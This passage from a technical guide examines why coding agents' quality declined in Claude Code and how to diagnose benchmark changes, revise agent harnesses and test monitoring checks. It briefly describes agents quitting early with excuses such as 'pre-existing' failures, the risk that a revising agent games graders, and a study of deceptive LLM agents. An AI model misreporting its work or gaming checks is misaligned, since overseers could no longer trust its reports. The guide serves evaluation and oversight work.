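send messages 6, 7 and 8, using recorded replies

assert the request for message 8 contains
       the reasoning from turns 6 and 7
```

The test has to continue past message 6, the first after the break. Old reasoning is supposed to disappear at that point, so the request looks the same with or without the bug. The test also has to run with each display setting and examine the request that the customers' version sends.

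Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

### A prompt line that passed the chosen tests

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

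As part of its continuing investigation into the earlier complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that one of these lines caused a 3% fall for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. The delay was short partly by luck, because without the earlier problems the engineers might have had no reason to test the line again.

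The evidence against this line is weaker than the evidence against the caching bug. Testing many lines raises the risk of a false alarm, and Anthropic gives neither the number of trials nor a margin of error. The drop appeared in two models, so chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic also writes that the line hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, which it doesn't name. Removing the line was still sensible because doing so had almost no downside.

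Users could hardly have identified this cause themselves, because anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on its first day got the new model and the new line together. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after the withdrawal, and that a script countering them improved the results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is one person's impression without a controlled comparison.

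### The Vanik–Laurenzo audit

The most detailed outside evidence came from one heavy user, the programmer Ben Vanik, who publishes as benvanik. He had Claude analyse his stored sessions from 30 January to 1 April 2026, a total of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, filed the results as a GitHub issue. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her saying that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences.

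| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 March | 8–23 March | 24 March–1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

Vanik had also written a stop hook, which ran whenever the agent tried to finish. It searched the agent's last message for about fifty phrases, such as "pre-existing" and "good stopping point". If it found one, the hook sent the agent a correction and made it continue. The audit reports that the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before.

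The audit concludes that Claude was reasoning less, and that users couldn't see the reduction because Anthropic had started hiding Claude's reasoning from them in early March.

### How far the audit can be trusted

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the audit and ended it with a plea to get back its "ability to think". Most of the measures are simple counts that a program can make reliably, but some of the totals don't agree. The stated total of stop-hook violations is 173, but the categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. For February, the audit lists 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, when nearly every prompt should need at least one request. Its claim that requests grew 80-fold from February to March is therefore unreliable, and so is the cost comparison based on it.

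Vanik's workload did grow sharply, though. He went from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, across ten projects. The audit's percentages imply that he averaged about 1,200 tool calls a day in the first period and about 6,000 a day between 8 and 23 March. New projects bring different kinds of work, which can change the number of files read per edit. Vanik's agents also used more helper agents for research. If a helper read a file and the main agent then edited it, the audit may have counted that as an edit to an unread file.

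The baseline is small because Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs. By the same arithmetic, the two good weeks contain only about 1,160 edits and 15 interruptions. Chance still can't explain the rise in interruptions, because 15 in about 16,000 calls suggests a true rate probably between 0.5 and 1.5 per 1,000, far below 5.9. A change in Vanik's habits might explain part of it. After 8 March he stopped running many agents at once and went back to supervising single sessions, and someone who watches one agent closely has more chances to interrupt it.

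The stop-hook count is the weakest evidence. Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which the agent had used it, so a count of zero before those incidents means little. A fairer comparison would search the older transcripts for the same phrases. Some of the phrases can also be true, since tests sometimes fail for reasons that predate the agent's work. Running the failing test on the original code would show whether the agent caused the failure, but Vanik's hook just sends the agent a message that nothing is pre-existing.

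The timing also suggests that Anthropic's three changes don't explain the whole decline. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before the first change. InfoQ writes that the reported symptoms align closely with the three changes. This fits the interruptions, which rose mostly after 8 March, but not the fall in reading. The audit is good evidence that Claude Code became much less useful to Vanik, but it can't establish why.

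### Cherny's reply and a possible fourth cause

Cherny answered on 6 April that the setting that hides Claude's reasoning only changed what users saw and had no effect on how much Claude reasoned. When the setting is on, the logs on a user's computer don't contain the reasoning, so Claude could have mistaken its absence from Vanik's logs for a real reduction.

The audit's own figures support him. Each block of reasoning carries a coded signature whose length closely tracked the length of the visible text, so Vanik could estimate the length of hidden reasoning too. The median was about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 after 12 March, when all of it was hidden. Most of the fall came before Anthropic hid any reasoning. The estimates also show no clear fall after Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, so either they are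 too crude to show one or Vanik wasn't using the default.

Cherny offered another explanation for the February fall. On 9 February, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason at each turn instead of working within a fixed budget. He said Anthropic had evaluated the change carefully and that it tended to work better. But the date of the switch fits the early fall in Vanik's figures better than the date of any of the three changes in the April account.

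Later in the discussion, a user called JamesSwift submitted five sessions, and Cherny read the transcripts. Every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to give some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off while the team investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but JamesSwift still got poor results.

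Anthropic's 23 April account doesn't mention adaptive thinking. Five sessions chosen by a dissatisfied user can't show how common the problem was, but adaptive thinking remains a plausible fourth cause.

In the same reply, Cherny defended medium effort as the best balance for most users and promised only to test high effort for business customers. Anthropic restored high effort for everyone the next day.

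### Signals that could have shortened each delay

Anthropic noticed the problem with the lower effort quickly, because users complained soon after the change. It then spent most of the 34 days trying to keep medium effort by improving the interface. Anthropic could have left a random group of users on high effort and compared the two groups' interruptions and the share of the agent's changes that users kept. Claude Code has enough users that this comparison would very quickly have detected even a one-point rise in interruptions. It would also have helped if Anthropic had agreed beforehand on how large a loss would make it reverse the change.

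The best early signal of the deleted reasoning was the number of tokens that Anthropic's servers processed without the cache. The design allowed for one message with a high count after each break, so a second one straight afterwards was a sign of a bug. Anthropic could have tracked this count for each message after a break, which would probably have exposed the bug within a day or two, even while the engineers couldn't reproduce it on their own machines.

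Complaints about allowances were a much less precise signal. On 12 April, *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026) reported rapid quota use, which Cherny linked partly to people returning to long sessions after the cache had expired. Anthropic had released the fix two days earlier, so the cause may have been the normal usage of long sessions or an old version still running. Distinguishing these causes takes a usage count for each message, because a complaint like this gives only the total.

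Anthropic should have run the broader evaluations on the length limit before releasing it. It could also have released the limit a week before or after Opus 4.7, so that a change in users' behaviour could be traced to one or the other. Outside monitoring would have helped little, because MarginLab's tracker runs only 200 tasks in four days, far too few to detect a 3-point fall.

Complaints also depend on somebody watching the agent. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that in automated pipelines, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later. A team that runs agents unattended would need its own tests to notice a decline like this one.

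### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic's promised remedies best address the length limit. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continue testing what individual lines do. It also told its developers that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model. Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the limit also affected people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

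More employees will use the exact version that customers have, which removes the internal experiment as an obstacle to finding the caching bug. The display change would still have been an obstacle, because it hid the bug in most command-line sessions of the customers' version too. Anthropic also says it is giving its code reviewer access to more repositories, which Opus 4.7 needed to find the bug afterwards.

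Changes that could reduce the model's intelligence will get a longer trial period, broader evaluations and a gradual release. The weakness is that somebody has to recognise such a change beforehand. Lowering the effort level clearly qualifies, but an engineer could easily have decided that the caching change didn't, because it looked like a way to save time and money in old sessions. It would be safer to apply the rule to any change in what the model receives, including deletions from its history.

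Anthropic also promised to explain product decisions in more depth through a new account on X and threads on GitHub. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a warning during an incident, not only a detailed explanation weeks later. A warning about the lower effort level would also have let users restore the old one, which took one command.

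### The September 2025 precedent

The company had been through something similar seven months earlier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the servers that run its models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. The fault at first affected 0.8% of requests, then grew when Anthropic changed how it spread traffic among its servers on 29 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.
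- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made the model produce unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- Also in late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, which sometimes caused the servers to discard the most likely next token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed it.

The earlier decline closely resembled the one in 2026. Users' reports contradicted one another because each fault affected different people, and unrelated code had hidden one of the faults. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so the engineers depended on examples that users chose to submit, as JamesSwift later did. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes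 a pattern in which apparent declines in a model often come from the tools or servers around it.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers. In its April 2026 account, Anthropic doesn't say whether those evaluations were running or what they showed. Evaluations that call the model directly couldn't have detected any of the three changes, because all three were in Claude Code and direct access to the model kept working normally. To detect the changes, evaluations would have to run through the released version of Claude Code with its default settings, and some would have to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it for several turns.

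## Finding the cause of a changed score and revising the harness

Suppose the website agent passes 72% of its suite in March. In April the team switches to a new model and a new version of its harness, and the score drops to 64%. Statistics can show that the drop is too large to attribute to chance, but not whether the cause was the model, the harness, the graders or the test machines. To find out, the team has to change one of these while holding the others fixed.

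### The order of the search

1. **Rerun the old version today.** The team runs March's model and harness on the same machines as April's. If the old version still scores about 72%, the new version is worse. If it now scores 65%, most of the fall comes from something both versions share, such as the graders or an outside service.
2. **Check the graders and the environment.** The team regrades March's stored results with April's graders, then runs each task's reference solution. If a stored repair passed in March and fails now, the agent isn't the cause.
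3. **Read the transcripts** of tasks whose results changed, with the old and new runs side by side.
4. **Vary the model and the agent harness separately,** by running all four combinations of old and new.

The first step costs as much as any other run of the suite, but it shows the team where to look next. It isn't always possible, because providers withdraw old models. A provider may also have changed the old model without announcing it, and the rerun would then lead the team to wrongly suspect the graders or the machines. The cheap checks for changes in hosted models can help detect such a change.

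Test environments can change without anyone touching them, which is a source of measurement drift. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) notes that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Some repairs were needed because outside software that the tasks relied on had changed.

A score can also rise without any gain in ability if a team opens up the agent's internet access between two rounds of testing. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warns that an agent with open access may find the known fix for an old bug instead of working out a fix itself.

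For the third step, Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* suggests asking which cases changed, where the two runs diverged, which tool call or result caused the divergence, and whether the grader treated both runs alike. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also links each step of a failed run to the prompt, tool description or code that shaped it, and records whether the step changed anything outside the agent. In one example, a payment request counts as successful but has no observable effect. An ordinary log of successes and errors would not show this.

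The fault may be in any part of the harness. Chen and colleagues examined the development records of 30 open-source agents and found flaws in all seven areas they looked at. Nearly every agent had flaws in its control flow, tools and logging, so a team that checks only the prompt will miss many of them.

### Two misread scores

When Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, tested a newer model on data analysis tasks, it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. According to Arize, which sells monitoring software and wrote up his talk, he read the transcripts before reporting the result. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This is often sensible, but here it also happened to avoid a fault in the test harness. Once Buleandra fixed the fault, much of the gain disappeared. Arize doesn't describe the fault or say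 how many points were left.

Rerunning the old model would not have exposed this error, because the old model did score nine points lower on the faulty test. The reference solutions might also have passed, if whoever wrote them used LIMIT too. Only the transcripts showed what the newer model was doing differently.

A drop in score can also be misread, as in a well-known case from 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Many readers concluded that the model had become worse at programming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code so that chat programs would display it properly. The test tried to run the whole answer, marks included, so even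 correct code failed.

The same study reported a collapse in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version almost always that it wasn't, so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer. The marks added to GPT-4's code were still drift, and they would have broken any program that ran the code directly, but stripping them out is much easier than replacing the model.

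### When the effect of a harness depends on the model

The fourth step needs all four combinations because a harness can help one model and hurt another. The pass rates below are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 68% |
| New model | 70% | 58% |

The new harness raises the old model's score by 8 points but lowers the new model's by 12. If the gains from changing each one alone had added up, the new model in the new harness would have scored 78%. It scored 58%, and the 20-point difference is the interaction between model and harness. A team that changed both at once would see only the drop from 60% to 58% and might decide that neither change did much.

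This could happen if the new harness made the agent write a plan before each task. The plan helped the old model, which tended to start editing too soon. The new model already planned by itself, so it now planned twice and ran out of time. The fall has no single cause here, but the team can still choose a good setup by keeping the new model and either going back to the old harness or removing the planning step and testing again.

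Measuring an interaction as precisely as a difference between two cells takes twice as many trials per cell, because the interaction combines the uncertainty of four pass rates instead of two. With 500 independent trials in each cell, the standard error is about 4.3 points for the interaction and 3 points for the difference.

If the harness caused the score to change, the team can narrow the search by removing components one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt.

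### Four models in four harnesses

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with four models in four harnesses (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents), on up to six benchmarks and with four attempts at each task. It analyses 52,168 runs, including those from some extra reference systems and harder conditions.

The ranking of the models depended on the harness. On SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in Codex CLI and lost by 32% to 63% in OpenCode. DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI could be chance, because it comes from only 180 attempts per model. The results on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, are more convincing:

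| | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 29.0% | 50.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 12.7% | 87.0% |

Each figure covers 300 attempts, and both leads are far too large to be due to chance. Codex CLI added 22 points for DeepSeek here and 74 for MiniMax. But MiniMax did twice as well on SWE-bench-45 in OpenCode as in Codex CLI, so Codex CLI isn't better for MiniMax on every benchmark.

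Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a run ended normally and left a result the grader could use, whether or not it was correct. This count helps locate a fault. If runs crash or time out, the problem may be in the tools or error recovery. If they end normally without a usable result, the problem may be in how the agent submits its work. If the result is usable but wrong, the team should look at the agent's planning and actions.

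A high rate of normal endings doesn't mean that the agent works well. On ClawMark, a benchmark of jobs that last several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 ended every run normally in Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it ended 88% of runs normally and scored 70. Zhang and colleagues found that in some runs the model reasoned about its next action but then output neither a tool call nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored 12, in 7% of runs in Codex CLI and in none in the other two harnesses. Most of the gap in scores must have another cause, because the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness.

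OpenCode was the best harness on average for the three models tested on all six benchmarks, though Codex CLI did slightly better with one of them, Qwen3.6. A team that has to serve several models could reasonably start with OpenCode. The study can't show which part of a harness caused the difference, because each harness kept its own prompts, tools and control loop.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

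ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. On its semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

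More reasoning didn't make up for the weaker harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Claude Code users had seen a similar problem in the spring, when a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning and the agent became forgetful.

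Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. In that harness the two models are 55 points apart, and the other 37 points of the reported gap come from giving Astra a different harness. A fair comparison could also use the Provider Adapter for both models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its scores, so Sol's 7.8% probably also understates what it can do.

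A team can choose between models by comparing their scores from the same harness, but to predict the performance its users will get, it needs scores from the harness it will release.

### Agents that revise the harness

Developers have begun using agents to revise harnesses. The agent collects failed runs, proposes a change, and tests the changed harness on a set of tasks. It keeps the change if the results improve and otherwise discards it.

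In the website example, the failed runs might show that the agent reports repairs as finished without running the tests. The revising agent might then add a hook that rejects such reports. If the repairs improve, it keeps the hook. The test tasks should include the question about the login code, to catch a hook that runs the tests unnecessarily.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind, AHE. It starts from a harness whose only tool runs shell commands. One agent attempts the tasks, a second looks for the causes of failures in the transcripts, and a third edits the harness. The third agent can change prompts, tools, memory, and code that runs between the model's steps, all of which are kept in separate files. With every edit, it must predict which tasks will start to pass and which might break. The next round tests these predictions, and the system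 reverts edits that didn't work.

Ten rounds of revision took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. When Lin and colleagues used the finished harness, without further changes, with other models or reasoning settings, scores rose by 2.3 to 10.1 points. These tests used the same 89 tasks, so they show that the changes help other models but don't show whether they help with other work.

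The editing agent predicted 51% of the tasks that an edit would fix, about five times as many as random guesses would have, but only 11% of the tasks that an edit would break. A team therefore can't rely on the agent's own explanation of why a change is safe. The new parts also interfered with each other. The memory, tools and intermediate code added 11.1 points in total when tested one at a time, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Several of these parts made the agent check its work again before finishing, which used up its time on long tasks.

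Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, tested a more structured system, LIFE-HARNESS, on tasks it had not seen. It can make four kinds of change:

- It can clarify the rules for using the tools.
- It can add advice on common jobs.
- It can correct or block an action that is bound to fail.
- It can step in when the agent repeats itself or stops making progress.

GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the harness, and a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did the tasks. In each of six rounds, a change was kept only if it raised the score on that round's batch of up to 50 training tasks. Xu and colleagues then froze the harness and tested it on new tasks from the same environments. The small model's average score rose from 27.9% to 59.5% on AgentBench, which includes database queries and simulated housework, and from 36.3% to 71.0% on customer service tasks.

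The same harnesses improved results in 116 of 126 combinations of 18 openly available models and seven environments. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less, between 2.8 and 4.4 points on average. Stronger models probably make fewer of the mistakes that the harnesses correct, such as sending a command in the wrong format.

### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

A system that tries many harnesses and reports the best score will overstate its gain. Suppose an agent proposes 20 harnesses that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 60%, and tests each on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will appear to score

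60 + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 73%.

Nothing has improved, and on new trials the winner would score about 60% again. With 500 tasks the winner would appear to score about 64%, because each score is more precise. The calculation assumes that every task has the same chance of success. If the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, scores vary less and the winner's score is less inflated.

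Part of AHE's 7.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 could be due to chance, because the reported score comes from its best round. With two attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the best of ten equally good harnesses would appear to gain roughly 3 to 5 points. AHE's rounds weren't equally good, since each built on the last, but 3 to 5 points is still large compared with the reported gain.

Accepting changes one at a time, under a rule like that of LIFE-HARNESS, can also let in useless or harmful changes. If a harness with a 60% success rate and an equally good changed version each attempt 50 tasks, the changed version will score higher about 46% of the time. Even a change that lowers the true success rate by 4 points will score higher about 30% of the time. Such chance results don't inflate the reported gains of LIFE-HARNESS, because Xu and colleagues measured them on new tasks after they had stopped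 making changes.

### A critique of the evidence for automatic revision

Wang and colleagues objected that earlier studies had tuned and scored their harnesses on the same tasks and hadn't checked whether simply making more attempts would have worked as well.

One experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1 compared five rounds of AHE with five attempts at each task in the original harness, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. When neither method had access to the test results, letting the models choose the best of their own five attempts gave an average score of 72.3%, compared with 68.2% for a single attempt and 67.4% for the harness revised by AHE.

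When both methods had access to the test results, the revised harness averaged 69.7% on a single attempt, about 2 points better than the original. Over AHE's five rounds, 79.0% of tasks passed at least once, compared with 82.0% in five attempts with the original harness. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from attempting each task five times.

This comparison shows that a rising score during a search is poor evidence of a better harness. It doesn't show that repeated attempts are the better method in practice, because the 82.0% depends on knowing which attempt passed the hidden tests, and a user usually doesn't know. Five attempts also cost five times as much on every task, while a team pays for a revised harness once.

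For the other objection, Wang and colleagues let AHE revise its harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The table compares this result with others for AHE on tasks it hadn't used:

| Test | Original harness | Revised by AHE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, average of three models | 63.2% | 63.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 75.6% | Lin and colleagues |
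| AgentBench, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 27.9% | 55.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Customer service tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.3% | 58.6% | Xu and colleagues |

The first two rows support the critique. Lin and colleagues describe the second as successful transfer, but 0.4 points is two tasks out of 500. The revised harness also used 12% fewer tokens there, which is more useful than the change in score.

The last two rows are evidence that automatic revision sometimes carries over to new tasks. Repeated attempts can't explain these results, because both harnesses had the same number of attempts at each new task. Whether revision carries over probably depends on why the model fails. A small model in an environment with fixed rules often fails because it misuses the tools, and a harness can correct that on every task. A strong model on Terminal-Bench already does well with one shell tool, and fixing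 its remaining failures may require better reasoning.

The flat result on Terminal-Bench is also uncertain, because a real gain of 4 or 5 points could easily go unnoticed with 34 tasks, three models and two runs. Wang and colleagues ran AHE for half as many rounds as its makers did, with one attempt per task in each round. They also switched off the part that looks up published harnesses, so that any gain would come from the revisions.

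Revising the harness did produce large gains in long games. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could rewrite its own memory, instructions and tools as it played, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both models wrote small programs to help them explore, such as one that compares two successive pictures of the game. They adapted the harness to one game at a time, so these results show that revision can help an agent with its current task, but not that it produces a harness worth reusing.

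### Safeguards for automatic revision

A team that lets an agent revise its harness can guard against most of these errors:

- **Use separate tasks for revising, choosing and reporting.** The team should use the reporting tasks only once, after all the changes. Otherwise the agent can raise its score by adding a note about which file handles logins, which helps with the login task and nothing else.
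- **Split by project where possible.** If repairs to the same website appear in all three groups, the final score shows how well the harness works on that website, not on another customer's.
- **Compare with extra attempts.** The original harness should get the same computing budget and the same test feedback.
- **Rerun the winner beside the old harness.** The scores that led the team to choose it are too high, so they shouldn't count in the final comparison.
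- **Keep the graders out of reach.** AHE's editing agent can't change the tests, the model or the amount of reasoning, any of which could raise the score without improving the harness.
- **Run the regression suite on every accepted change,** since the agent that proposes a change rarely foresees what it will break.
- **Test again after a change of model,** because a revision that helped the old model may hurt the new one.

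These rules are hard for a small team to follow. If the team sets aside 50 tasks for the final report, one run has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the team must either do several runs or accept that it can detect only large gains.

People should still review the changes. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked nineteen models to build a complete harness from a written specification and ran 328 tests on each result. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53% of them. Building a harness from scratch is harder than editing one, but a model that fails nearly half of these tests could easily introduce a fault that the team's own test suite doesn't cover.

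## Testing whether the checks themselves work

If the live check for a successful `make test` raises no alarm for a month, the agent may have run the tests before every report, or an update may have changed the log so that the check no longer recognises a finished repair and never runs. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler asks whether sensors that never fire indicate high quality or inadequate detection. She wants a way to measure how good a harness is, as mutation testing does for tests.

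*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a silently broken check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. An LLM judge scored each simulated conversation, and a separate gate decided whether it passed. In one batch of 100, the gate failed no conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The judge had detected many of the problems. It flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate passed all 220 because it checked only for crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions. Nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate. Testing the gate with one deliberately faulty conversation would have exposed this. The judge also had only three categories to choose from, so it put 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under "brand voice".

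### Planting known faults

A team can test its checks by planting faults and counting how many the checks catch. For the website agent, it might plant these:

| Planted fault | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| A repair that rejects an empty password but accepts a missing one | The hidden login tests |
| A session record with the test run removed | The assertion about `make test` |
| An instruction file without the rule about testing | The behavioural tests |
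| A session in which the agent also edits an unrelated payment page | The LLM judge, and the person who receives its alerts |

The team should also record how long each detection takes. This is easier with planted faults because the team knows when they began, which it may not know for a real fault. If the judge flags the payment edit within an hour but nobody opens the alert for two days, a better judge won't shorten the delay much. The team should plant faults only in copies and test accounts, not on customers' websites, and the reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are planted.

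Mutation testing, which exposed gaps in the tests of Böckeler's dashboard, does this systematically. Each faulty version of the code is called a mutant, and the mutation score is

mutants caught / (all mutants − mutants that behave exactly like the original).

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used this score in *TestSuiteBench* to grade tests written by coding agents. They took 165 open-source applications and made about 74 mutants of each, where each mutant broke a single requirement. The agents had to write a full test suite from a written specification. Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests caught only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's tests caught 50.1%, and the other four models' tests caught less than 40%.

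Almost all of Opus 5's tests were valid, since 96% passed on the correct program, but they didn't test enough. In one case, a command had to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that used only one path, so the mutant passed. These mutants were probably harder to catch than most real faults, because Egashira and colleagues refined them to break as little as possible.

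The same method works on an agent's instructions. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) has a second agent write faulty versions of a prompt, with mistakes a careless developer might make. It then checks that each version changes the first agent's behaviour, and 87% did. This check is needed because an agent may still run a project's tests after someone deletes the instruction to do so, in which case the prompt's own tests should still pass. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports separate scores for changes to the prompt, tools, model and context, so a team can see which part its tests cover worst.

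Agents also vary from run to run, so one failed trial doesn't prove that the suite has caught a mutant. Suppose the agent normally skips the tests in 2% of trials, but skips them in 30% with a faulty prompt. If the alarm goes off at two or more skips in ten trials, it catches the faulty prompt 85% of the time and gives a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If it goes off at even one skip, it catches the faulty prompt 97% of the time but gives a false alarm 18% of the time.

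Researchers disagree about how well planted faults stand in for real ones. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the mutation score a useful guide to finding real faults. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites others in which faults planted by hand behaved differently, and the link between mutation score and finding real faults weakened sharply once researchers controlled for the size of the test suite. A team can avoid some of this problem by replanting faults that have already reached its users.

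### What a clean record can rule out

As with the review of live sessions, *n* independent runs without a failure leave a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the true failure rate. This assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only a share *s*, the bound rises to about 3/(*sn*). For 600 runs without an alarm, this gives:

| Share of failures the check catches | Upper bound on the true failure rate |
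|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 0% | No bound |

By the same rule, a check that catches all 20 planted faults could still miss up to about 15% of faults of that kind. The ordering agent's gate caught none of 23 defects, so it would probably catch at most 13% of such defects in the long run.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

A team can measure what share of failures a judge catches by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for a judge that looks for lies. Two people labelled 60 dialogues without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 of the dialogues to develop the judge's instructions and kept the other 30 for a final test. People labelled the test dialogues only after the instructions were fixed.

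A judge had to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 on both halves, and no more than 15% of the lies it reported could be false alarms. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is more informative than accuracy when failures are rare. If 4% of runs are bad, a judge that approves everything is right 96% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

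Two rates from the comparison matter most. Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it clears. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 8% of the website agent's 10,000 daily sessions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)
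= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 4%.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Good sessions | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Only 320 of the 800 flags, or 40%, are correct. Good sessions are so much more common than bad ones that even a 5% error rate on them produces most of the flags. The judge still narrows the search, because it raises the share of bad sessions among those to review from 4% to 40%, but a reviewer who finds that most flags are wrong may conclude that it is useless.

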